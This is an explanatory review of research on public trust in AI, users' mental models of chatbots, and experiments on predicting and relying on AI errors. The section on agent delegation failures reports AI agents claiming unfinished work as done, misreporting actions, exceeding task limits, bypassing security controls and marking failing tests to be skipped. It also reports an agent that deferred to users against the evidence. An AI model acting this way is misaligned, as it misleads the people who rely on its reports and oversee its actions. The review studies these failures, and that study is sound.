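Poll results depend heavily on the answers people can choose from. For example, 57% of people in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll considered AI bad for society, compared with 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few weeks earlier. Almost everyone in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll chose either good or bad, while half of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were not sure or did not answer. Among those who took a side in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 78% were negative.

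People also mean different things by "AI". When Pew asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Two people can therefore give the same answer about trust for unrelated reasons. Many people also encounter AI without choosing to, as when a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. In the Pew survey, 60% said they read such summaries and another 10% were not sure.

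A poll cannot show how much trust would be right, even with a precise definition of trust. When Quinnipiac published its April 2025 results, the pollsters called the public's scepticism "reassuring", according to The Hill's *Many Americans share mistrust of artificial intelligence*. A year later the level of trust was almost the same, but Jaiswal listed "too little trust" among the public's warnings about AI. Neither poll could settle whether the public was sensible or too cautious, because neither compared people's answers with the performance of a particular tool.

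The correct answer to Quinnipiac's question depends on the task. In the European Broadcasting Union's test, about 20% of answers to news questions had major accuracy errors, so a person who cared only about those errors could correctly say "most of the time". For an agent working on tasks at its 50% time horizon, "some of the time" would be more accurate. Respondents have to give one answer for all such cases, so two people with the same beliefs about each task could answer differently.

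The same poll's question about medical scans has a similar problem. Quinnipiac asked people what they would want to rely on if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading scans, and 81% chose both, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, another Quinnipiac computer scientist, took this as a sign of low trust in AI. But people weren't told how accurate the human and the AI would be together, so those who chose both may have expected two readers to catch more than one reader would.

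Polls are even weaker evidence of reliance, which depends on more than trust. Few people told AP-NORC that AI information is easy to verify, so some may well accept answers from tools they say they distrust.

### A campus chatbot compared with ChatGPT

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025), a study at a German university, went further than most surveys by asking people how often they noticed hallucinations and then testing the tools. The researchers surveyed 526 students and employees between March and May 2025. Their main results come from 116 people who regularly used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot.

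The campus chatbot ran by default on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that also powered ChatGPT at the time, and the university had not trained it further. The university had set the temperature to 0, stated that it would not use chats for training, and built an interface with its own logo and colours. The campus chatbot gave a warning only on the login page, whereas ChatGPT showed a permanent notice below the text box that it can make mistakes.

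On five-point scales, users gave the campus chatbot an average of 3.60 for trust and ChatGPT 3.08. For noticing hallucinations, the averages were 3.23 for the campus chatbot and 3.85 for ChatGPT, so users believed they saw fewer in the campus chatbot. The difference remained among the 68 people who had never switched the campus chatbot to another model. Users reported being equally careful with both tools, for instance in checking important information elsewhere, but answers to the three questions about care did not correlate well, which makes the combined measure less reliable.

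The researchers then gave both chatbots 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The campus chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. In a second test of 10,000 examples, the chatbots had to recognise hallucinations in existing text. The campus chatbot was correct on 71.9% and ChatGPT on 70.1%. This test is less relevant to users, who mostly need to know how often a chatbot makes things up itself.

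Hannig and colleagues conclude that users may underestimate the risk of hallucinations in the campus chatbot, perhaps because of university branding and the lack of a warning. The result is suggestive, but the gap between 25 and 19 is small for a test of 50 questions. If the two tools had the same error rate, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in five. A safer conclusion is that the test gave no sign that the campus chatbot hallucinated less, although its users thought it did.

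Users may also have noticed fewer hallucinations from the campus chatbot because they used it for different tasks. They used it almost entirely for study or work, but used ChatGPT for private purposes as well. The survey instructions limited answers to study and work, but memories of mistakes in private use could still have influenced ratings of ChatGPT. TruthfulQA may also not reflect the errors users would have met, because it tests popular misconceptions, which few people at a university regularly ask a chatbot about. Most used both tools to review or improve their own texts.

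The trust result is less secure than the one for hallucinations. When the researchers compared people who used only the campus chatbot with people who used only ChatGPT, the difference in trust disappeared, but the difference in noticed hallucinations remained. People who trusted the university more also trusted both chatbots more, by a similar amount, which would be surprising if the university's reputation were the main reason for trusting its chatbot. Hannig and colleagues did not vary the logo and the warning separately, so they cannot say which of them, if either, affected what users noticed, and they recommend experiments that test each one separately.

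## How users explain AI mistakes in interviews and online posts

How users explain a chatbot's mistake affects which mistakes they expect next. A lawyer who finds an invented case in an answer may think the tool searched a bad database, or that it made the case up to please her. Opinion polls rarely ask about such explanations, so researchers learn about them from interviews, open-ended questionnaires and posts in online forums. These sources can show that some people reason in a particular way, but not how common that reasoning is.

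### An error or an act

*How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025) examines reactions to what it calls nonsensical hallucinations, which are meaningless replies to a user's request. The more familiar hallucinations read like fact. The researchers asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience nonsensical replies. They held semi-structured interviews, which cover prepared topics but let the interviewer follow up on what each person says.

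Participants who had a background in computer science, or who already used language models consistently, treated the nonsense as an error, while novices saw it as something the model had done of its own accord. The replies also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT, from polite and soothing to either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind. Rapp and colleagues think this unease may reveal an underlying fear of AI. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, interpret the contrast between the two groups as a difference in preparation, since experienced users could attribute the reply to a machine and carry on, while novices had no explanation for it.

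The experienced users described the mechanism more accurately. ChatGPT 3.5 generated the nonsense the same way it generated sensible replies, one word at a time, with no step where it decided to misbehave. But "error" can also mislead if people take it to mean a malfunction. They may then assume that the tool is correct whenever it is working properly, when a language model can invent a court case while its software runs as designed. The nonsense was also easy to spot, so neither group had to explain the kind of plausible wrong answer that ends up in court filings.

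Twenty interviews can show that both readings exist, but not what share of novices would see nonsense as an act. They also can't show that experience changes people's minds. Regular users may have learned to see nonsense as an error, or people who find it sinister may never become regular users. ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so participants may have seen stranger output than a new user would today.

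*The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that malfunctions reminded people attached to an AI companion that they were dealing with a machine. One woman who had come to regard ChatGPT as a romantic partner "downgraded" it to a friend after a technical failure. Failures seem to disturb whatever picture of the chatbot the user already has, so someone who thinks of it as a polite service may instead begin to see a mind in it.

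The way people talk about AI is a poor guide to what they believe about it. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) quotes a communications worker who said that generative AI seems to have an idea of right and wrong. It notes that such language does not guarantee a deep belief but can still influence how people behave towards a system. Explanations in human terms also come easily, and the review *Large language models for promoting physical activity* suggests that they can feel more reassuring than an account based on computations nobody can see. They did not reassure the people Rapp and colleagues interviewed, perhaps because a person who suddenly talked nonsense would also be alarming.

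Specialists also borrow their terms from the human mind. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that none of three popular metaphors for factual mistakes, "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting", improves our understanding. "Hallucination", for instance, suggests faulty perception, but a model that answers from its training alone isn't perceiving anything. The word is still a convenient label for invented content, as long as people don't take it as an explanation of the mistake.

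### What people think happens inside the tool

Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 for a study of privacy, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024). They identified three mental models of how the tool generates a response.

Four participants thought of the AI as magic. To them, a message goes in and an answer comes out, and one said she had never thought about what happens in between. Users who think this way have no basis for predicting what kind of mistake the AI will make, except their past experience with it. That experience may mislead them when they try a different kind of task, because AI can do well on one task and fail at another that seems no harder (the "jagged frontier").

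Eight people, the largest group, saw ChatGPT as a "super searcher" that looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. One of them assumed that humans helped to produce the answers. A user who thinks of ChatGPT as a searcher would expect every statement to come from a source, and might blame a mistake on an outdated website. They would also expect no answer when there was nothing to find. But a model can cite a case that no court ever decided, and such a citation has no source at all. Many products now do search the web, so the belief is partly right, which may make it harder to give up. Even with search, a model can misreport the pages it was given.

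The other six people the researchers classified saw ChatGPT as a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from academic criticism of language models. All six had technical backgrounds and understood that a trained model generates each word in turn, with an element of chance. They would correctly expect fluent mistakes and varying answers to the same question, but knowing how the words are generated is not enough to identify which answers are wrong. The word "parrot" also suggests a tool that can only repeat what it has heard, so it could lead people to underestimate a product that runs calculations or tests its own code.

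Zhang and colleagues studied what people disclose to chatbots, so these expectations about mistakes are inferences from the three models, not observed behaviour.

One interview participant believed that ChatGPT adapted its model to her personally, because its responses improved during a conversation. A user who believes this may expect a mistake she corrects in one conversation not to recur in the next. But a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, do not change while people use it. A correction affects later answers in the same conversation because it becomes part of the text the model continues from. It carries over to a new conversation only if the product stores it.

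*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists this confusion about memory among common "folk theories", each of which mistakes a real feature of language models for the whole. "Folk" means that the explanation is informal, whoever gives it, and Lin finds examples in publishers' official policies. For example, the academic publisher SAGE warns that a model's knowledge of a topic may be incomplete because its training data end in a certain year. Lin objects that this ignores a finished product's ability to look up current information. The table adapts Lin's analysis to an ordinary user.

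| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leads a user to expect | Where the expectation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Developers first train a model to predict the next word | Plausible text and nothing more | A product that connects the model to search or other software can carry out tasks |
| It is the average of the internet | A model learns which continuations are likely | Bland, conventional answers | Each answer is a single draw, and prompts and settings can change it |
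| It just memorises its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | A real text behind every answer | Models also recombine what they have learned, so an answer may have no original |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but a product may store information separately | Corrections that last for ever, or a fresh start every time | Memory depends on what the product stores and reuses |
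| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | A neutral, unaltered model underneath | The training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks without a human-like mind | Human judgement, or no useful ability | Reliability varies by task, and users have to establish it for each one |

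Lin's list is a conceptual argument and does not measure how many users hold each view. The last misconception probably affects reliance most directly, because a person who assumes the tool thinks like a human may give it tasks it does badly, while one who assumes it understands nothing may reject good answers. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether people who understand the technology better can also predict its failures.

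### What users report about AI agents

Forum posts describe mistakes people encountered in their own work rather than in tasks set by a researcher. Li, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Trustworthy AI*, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, from November 2022 to June 2025. They sorted the risks users mentioned into the seven categories of a US government framework. The most common category was validity and reliability, which covers wrong and invented answers.

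AI agents give people more to complain about, because an agent can finish a task but do it in a way its user never wanted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases delegation failures. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI tools. They counted it as a delegation failure when an agent falsely claimed to have finished the work, but not when it could not solve a programming problem.

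The researchers drew up a first list of categories from 120 posts that described failures. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, reviewed the results by hand, and added six categories. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. When they used GPT-5.1 to apply it to the whole collection, they found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, and 6,623 separate instances of failure.

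| Group | Share of instances | Most reported category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence to instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Works on things outside the task (7.5%) |
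| Social norms | 6.8% | Expresses more certainty than is warranted (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | (single category) |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | (single category) |

One user later found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported updating them all. When a user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped, which is an example of deceptive optimisation (meeting a target while missing its purpose).

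The 4,367 posts make up 2.7% of the collection, but this is not a failure rate. Many posts do not describe a task, and people are more likely to write about a dramatic failure than a dull one. GPT-5.1 also missed some failures. Checked against human judgements, about 95% of its labels were correct, but it left out about a third of those it should have assigned.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of reported instances, while the share involving stopping and use of resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them larger tasks. These shares do not show whether agents failed less often overall, because a fall in one category's share raises the combined share of the others.

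### Why serious failures may be harder to notice

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, of whom 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Each participant read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failures. They said whether each failure had happened to them, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they rated as more serious were also the ones they rated as harder to notice.

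Users probably learn mostly about an agent's milder failures, because those are more likely to appear in the text they read. Flattery and excessive certainty are visible in an agent's reply, but an agent that bypasses a security control may finish the job and leave no sign of it in its report. A manager who judges an agent by the mistakes she has caught may conclude that it is wordy and a little too agreeable but basically safe, because she is least likely to see the mistakes that would change her mind.

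People's experiences fit this explanation. Fifteen of the 17 people asked said an agent had deferred to them against the evidence, but only 1 of 14 said an agent had exposed information. Across all 23 categories of failure, more people reported experiencing the ones that were easier to notice (a correlation of 0.46). A failure that few people reported may be rare, or it may usually go unnoticed.

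The severity finding comes from opinions about written scenarios, not from a test of whether participants would spot the failures in practice. People may have rated a failure as severe partly because it is hard to notice and could do damage for longer. In that case, the two ratings would partly measure the same thing. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the exact ranking of the failures is uncertain.

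Memory is another weakness of this kind of research. Before seeing any scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had not met their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example of a delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. No one mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said it had happened to them. The number of people who recognised a failure in a scenario had almost no correlation with how often participants recalled it unprompted or how often it came up on Reddit. Reading a scenario may make some people think they remember something similar, but an interviewer who only asks what has gone wrong will probably hear about an unrepresentative selection of mistakes.

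### Why people keep using tools that have failed them

Many people say that hallucinations have not reduced their trust. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of chatbot users had personally encountered hallucinations. When asked about their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Trust could stay unchanged for different reasons. Some participants had been sceptical from the beginning, so a mistake only confirmed what they expected, while others may not have noticed the mistakes. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The survey itself also changed some participants' attitudes. After seeing its example of a hallucination, one responded, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

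In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain continued AI use through people's sense of agency, without relying on trust. They define human agency as a person's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. From April to June 2025, they studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Participants often felt that AI had increased their agency. One had fixed a door with a chatbot's help, and another had learned enough about autism services to question the clinicians who treated his son. Participants weighed the tools' mistakes against gains like these.

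Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she believed that AI had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and the failure mattered little to her by comparison. Dagmar, a German lawyer, used chatbots for translation in her practice even though she found it hard to tell their wrong results from correct ones.

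Sal, an American medical student, asked an AI tool for investment advice, and it invented a figure. He noticed only after a long exchange, but laughed it off. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he told the researchers. In Lee and See's terms, he relied on the tool without trusting it, which would help explain why national polls find wide use of AI alongside low trust. But his low trust had not led him to check the figure.

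The researchers recruited people who used chatbots every day, so the study left out anyone who had given up after a serious failure. Several members of the research team work at Google, which makes its own chatbot. The researchers also stress that the perceived gains may not translate into lasting abilities. Some participants shared that doubt, and one worried that he was "getting dumb" because he had felt the urge to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. People with unstable lives reported the largest gains and used chatbots for more sensitive matters, but they may also have the least to fall back on when a chatbot fails.

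Chat logs don't depend on users' memories. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. An apology from ChatGPT was the best predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. The researchers suggest that people find it rewarding when a failed exchange is put right. But apologies often follow complaints, so they may simply identify students who were engaged enough to argue. An apology also isn't evidence that the second answer is better than the first.

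Students were more likely to give up on ChatGPT after becoming frustrated or having to keep rewording their requests. When it declined a task, this discouraged them from using it at least as much as an outright error did. These findings come from only 36 students at an early stage of the technology, so they may not generalise. But if other users react the same way, developers have a commercial reason to build tools that guess, on top of the incentive created by the benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

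## Experiments on whether people can predict where AI will fail

Someone who has watched a chatbot solve a physics problem will probably expect it to do simple arithmetic. Interviews and forum posts can reveal expectations like this, but not how often they are right. Researchers can measure that in an experiment by asking people to predict how an AI tool will do on a task and comparing the predictions with its results. Several experiments suggest that people predict an AI's performance much as they would predict another person's, which works only some of the time.

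### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how likely it is to get another question right. They call this the human generalization function.

Researchers used an online survey to measure how people revise their predictions about a language model after seeing one of its answers. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely the model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers did not name the model, so its reputation could not affect the estimates. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions drawn from 79 benchmark tasks, including maths, law, literature and logic puzzles.

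Most randomly chosen pairs left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the judgements so far and used it to find pairs more likely to change them. They collected 18,972 judgements in total, and each of the last 492 was the majority verdict of at least eight people.

The researchers also used BERT to model how people generalise. They gave it the text of the two questions and whether the answer to the first was correct, and it predicted whether a person would revise an estimate. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, it correctly distinguished them about 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the answer was correct scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For random pairs, BERT's average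 predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

An example adapted from the paper shows how generalising in this way can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a user has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. She gains one point for each right answer and loses four for each wrong one, so she should use a model only where she thinks it has at least an 80% chance of being right. She starts by putting that chance at 60% for single-variable calculus. Then she sees model B solve a problem in multivariable calculus, which students usually learn later, and raises her estimate for single-variable calculus to 90%. She gives model B all 30 questions. When she tries model A on calculus, it fails, so she uses it only for arithmetic.

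| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Arithmetic | Arithmetic and multivariable calculus |
| Questions she gives it | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 10 |
| Her score | 10 | −20 |

Model B can do everything model A can and more, but she ends up worse off with it because one impressive answer led her to use it for single-variable calculus. If a wrong answer lost her less than one point, model B would be the better choice.

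In the survey, participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that a line of arithmetic would also be answered correctly. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions, then failed an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by using BERT to estimate how confident people would be in each answer, then scoring how well that confidence matched the model's results. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure of an answer, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where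 mistakes are serious.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in the answers a model gets wrong, and that confidence works out at a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The formula also adjusts for the number of mistakes, so GPT-4 does not score higher for making fewer. The estimates assume that a person has seen only one answer, but regular users see hundreds. All eight models are now several generations old, though the calculus example would apply to any tool whose abilities are not correlated the way a person's are.

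### Human difficulty as a guide to AI errors

If AI failed mainly on questions that people find hard, users could predict its errors by judging how hard each question is. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, answering geography and science questions, and doing practical jobs such as changing the times in a schedule. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on what percentage of people participants would expect to get it wrong.

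Models were less accurate on questions that humans find harder, so difficulty for humans was a useful guide to average accuracy. But models still failed some of the easiest questions, and the only clear case in which users could stop worrying about mistakes was GPT-4 on easier science questions. GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

The oldest models often produced no usable answer, which at least warned the user. Later models, trained to follow instructions, gave more right answers but also replaced many of the non-answers with plausible wrong ones. In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. Participants often accepted wrong answers. They could recognise hard questions but didn't reject more of the answers to them. They caught mistakes reliably only in easy additions and many of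 the anagrams, where checking is simple.

Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own field. The researchers also left out models that reason at length or use other software, as many current products do. The finding that newer models were less reliable covers 2020 to 2023 and does not show whether the trend continued.

People also expect AI to do worse on problems that humans find harder, even when it doesn't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. They paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. Those predicting ChatGPT's performance still expected it to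 do worse on harder problems, though their expectations fell with difficulty only about half as steeply as expectations of a person.

Participants also judged ChatGPT's results as they would a person's. They lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. One of the researchers said on the podcast Colloquy that it led people to overestimate the AI on easier problems and underestimate it on harder ones.

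Zhou's team found that how hard people consider a question predicted whether AI would answer it correctly, while Dreyfuss and Raux found that it did not. The range of questions probably explains much of the difference. In a test that runs from tiny sums to 100-digit additions, some questions are harder than others for almost any solver, but the problems in a school maths test are much more alike. If so, a user's sense of difficulty is more useful for separating trivial requests from very demanding ones than for ranking the ordinary requests in between.

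Projection can also affect which mistakes put people off. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting chatbot, had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. One useless answer explains where in the car to install the seat, which is a mistake a person might make. Another discusses the best brand of baby food, a mistake a person would be very unlikely to make.

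Among parents who saw the more humanlike mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot rather than to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes. But according to Colloquy, Dewey's answers were helpful 95% of the time, so parents who turned away because of a strange mistake gave up a good tool. Strange mistakes even have the advantage of being easy to notice, since a parent who asks about car seats will see at once that an answer about baby food is wrong.

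### Tests of newer models

More recent tests suggest that what people find difficult is still a partial guide to where AI will fail. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a check of 100 items in which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the human consensus on 3 of the 79 items that people found clear and 6 of the 21 they found uncertain. Some of those six disagreements may not be mistakes, since people were unsure of the answers themselves. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested models on sentences that lead readers to a wrong first interpretation, and found that the order of difficulty for larger models was closer to the order for people than it was for smaller models.

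How hard people find a word puzzle is only a rough guide to whether an AI model will solve it. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that models generally did better on Dutch puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong.

AI models can also fail at tasks that most people manage. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83% of people found the word "loll" in puzzles that contained it, while models missed it 98% of the time. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than they agreed with people, although the two comparisons used different measures. If this holds for other tasks, experience with one AI tool may be a better guide to where another will fail than intuitions about people.

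AI still does not seem fully reliable on easy questions either. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from a set of simple benchmarks and checked every remaining error by hand. Almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

Asking a model how hard a task is may not help much in predicting whether it will fail. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could pick out the hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings had little connection with how often the models succeeded.

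These tests measured the models, not their users. To find out whether people have become better at predicting failures, researchers would have to repeat the prediction experiments with current tools.

### Bidding to use a tool that makes mistakes

A person's prediction of where an AI tool will fail may not determine whether they use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured what people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it fail. The 577 participants, all US adults, first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Depending on the group, it made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

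Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price, not the bid, and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what they think using the tool is worth. Someone who expects a 60% chance of success should value each use at $0.30. If she bids $0.40, she may have to pay $0.35 for something worth $0.30 to her. If she bids $0.20, she may miss the chance to buy it for $0.25.

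The last column of the table shows the average bid divided by the reward, which is the chance of success that would justify the bid for someone indifferent to risk.

| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate participants saw | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People bid less after seeing more errors, as the researchers had expected. But the success rate fell by 40 percentage points from the first row to the last, while the chance implied by their bids fell by only 12. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered bids in every group. Dislike of risk could also have lowered them.

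The researchers had also expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. Average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers considered an effect of five cents meaningful, and the study was large enough for this result to make an effect of that size unlikely.

There were two exceptions. In a questionnaire, participants expected AI to be less useful after seeing easy errors than after seeing hard ones. And among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. Both results fit Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that easy mistakes damage people's opinion of a tool, though the damage may be too small to change what most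 people will pay.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment is how closely a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it excels at arithmetic but can't use language, yet they match what people expect and people are certain about them. When a tool's abilities don't match expectations, users can still reach clarity through experience or because the pattern of failures is easy to notice.

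In the diagram experiment, both patterns were easy to notice. Participants who saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams may have been surprised, but they could still learn where it would fail, which would explain why the bids were so similar. The researchers did not vary how easy the patterns were to notice, so this explanation is untested. They suggest an experiment in which errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, and expect such errors to reduce use more than errors on easy tasks do.

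### Which patterns people can learn

A large experiment on social media feeds gives a better idea of which patterns people notice. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. Participants studied the feed, then practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback after each guess. In the final test, they predicted more rankings without feedback.

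The researchers theorize that people can predict an algorithm only if it is available, compact and aligned. An available algorithm uses an idea that comes readily to mind, a compact one is simple enough to grasp as a single idea, and an aligned one applies the idea as the person would. Participants predicted algorithms that met all three conditions with 85% accuracy, compared with 54% for the rest, where guessing would give 50%. They predicted even the hardest algorithm that met all three conditions more accurately (79.6%) than the easiest of the others (61.6%).

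Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict a ranking by severe toxicity, even though it came from a complex machine-learning system. They did badly when the ranking depended on the proportion of commas in a post's punctuation, which is simple to calculate but which few people would think of. They also did badly when an algorithm favoured good writing in posts with few likes and bad writing in posts with many, a rule whose two halves are familiar but don't form a single idea.

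Participants who could not find the rule tended to fall back on familiar explanations. When likes, views and similar counts did not affect the ranking, 44% believed they did. Others added factors whenever a prediction failed, and ended up with theories too vague to test.

Popowski and colleagues warn that their theory would need changes to cover predicting errors, because people often need to know something about a system's inner workings to detect its mistakes. They also deliberately included some unpredictable algorithms, and tested only one kind of task. By analogy, though, users should find it easier to learn that a chatbot without web search fails on recent events than that it fails on certain combinations of wording and topic. The first pattern is a single familiar idea, and users can recognise the risky questions before asking them.

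### When experience makes a tool predictable

Even with clear feedback, people do not always learn where a tool is weak. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the blue problems but only 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI.

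One group saw an AI with a name, which typed out its answers as chatbots do, while the other saw a nameless "black box". After 60 decisions, 55% of the chatbot group chose the best policy for a final set of problems and 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 73% and 15% of the black-box group. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the results suggest that a humanlike design can make a tool's weaknesses harder to learn.

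Participants also had little to gain by learning. For ten problems of each colour, the best policy would produce 14.4 successes on average, compared with 13.2 for using the AI on every problem. The researchers had chosen the success rates to make overuse likely. A larger penalty might have taught people faster, although *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people kept expecting an AI's different abilities to be correlated after seeing evidence that they were not. Consultants in a field experiment with GPT-4 made harmful misjudgements of this kind in more realistic work.

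Outside the laboratory, nobody colours the problems, and users often do not find out whether an answer was right. Rare failures are especially hard to learn about. If a tool fails on 5% of one kind of task, a user who tries it on 20 such tasks has a 36% chance of seeing no failures. If she notices only half of the failures, that chance rises to 60%. She may then conclude that the tool is safe for that kind of task, when she has been lucky or has missed a mistake.

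Experience is therefore most useful where failures are fairly common, follow a pattern that users can recognise in advance, and are discovered soon afterwards. A translator can learn within weeks that a tool mishandles a certain type of contract clause, but a client who cannot read the translation could use the same tool for years without finding out. The translator would have to test the tool again with each new version of the model, because it can fail on different clauses.

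## Experiments on how far people rely on AI answers, and what corrects them

People who can't predict where an AI tool will fail still have to decide whether to accept each answer. Unlike opinion polls, experiments can measure these decisions directly by recording which right and wrong answers people accept.

Older experiments on advice from computers seem to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms a person. Logg and colleagues (2019) described algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Both can occur if people expect a lot of a computer at first and lower their expectations after seeing it fail. Recent experiments with chatbots fit this account, but also suggest that people often don't learn from a chatbot's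 failures unless someone else points them out.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

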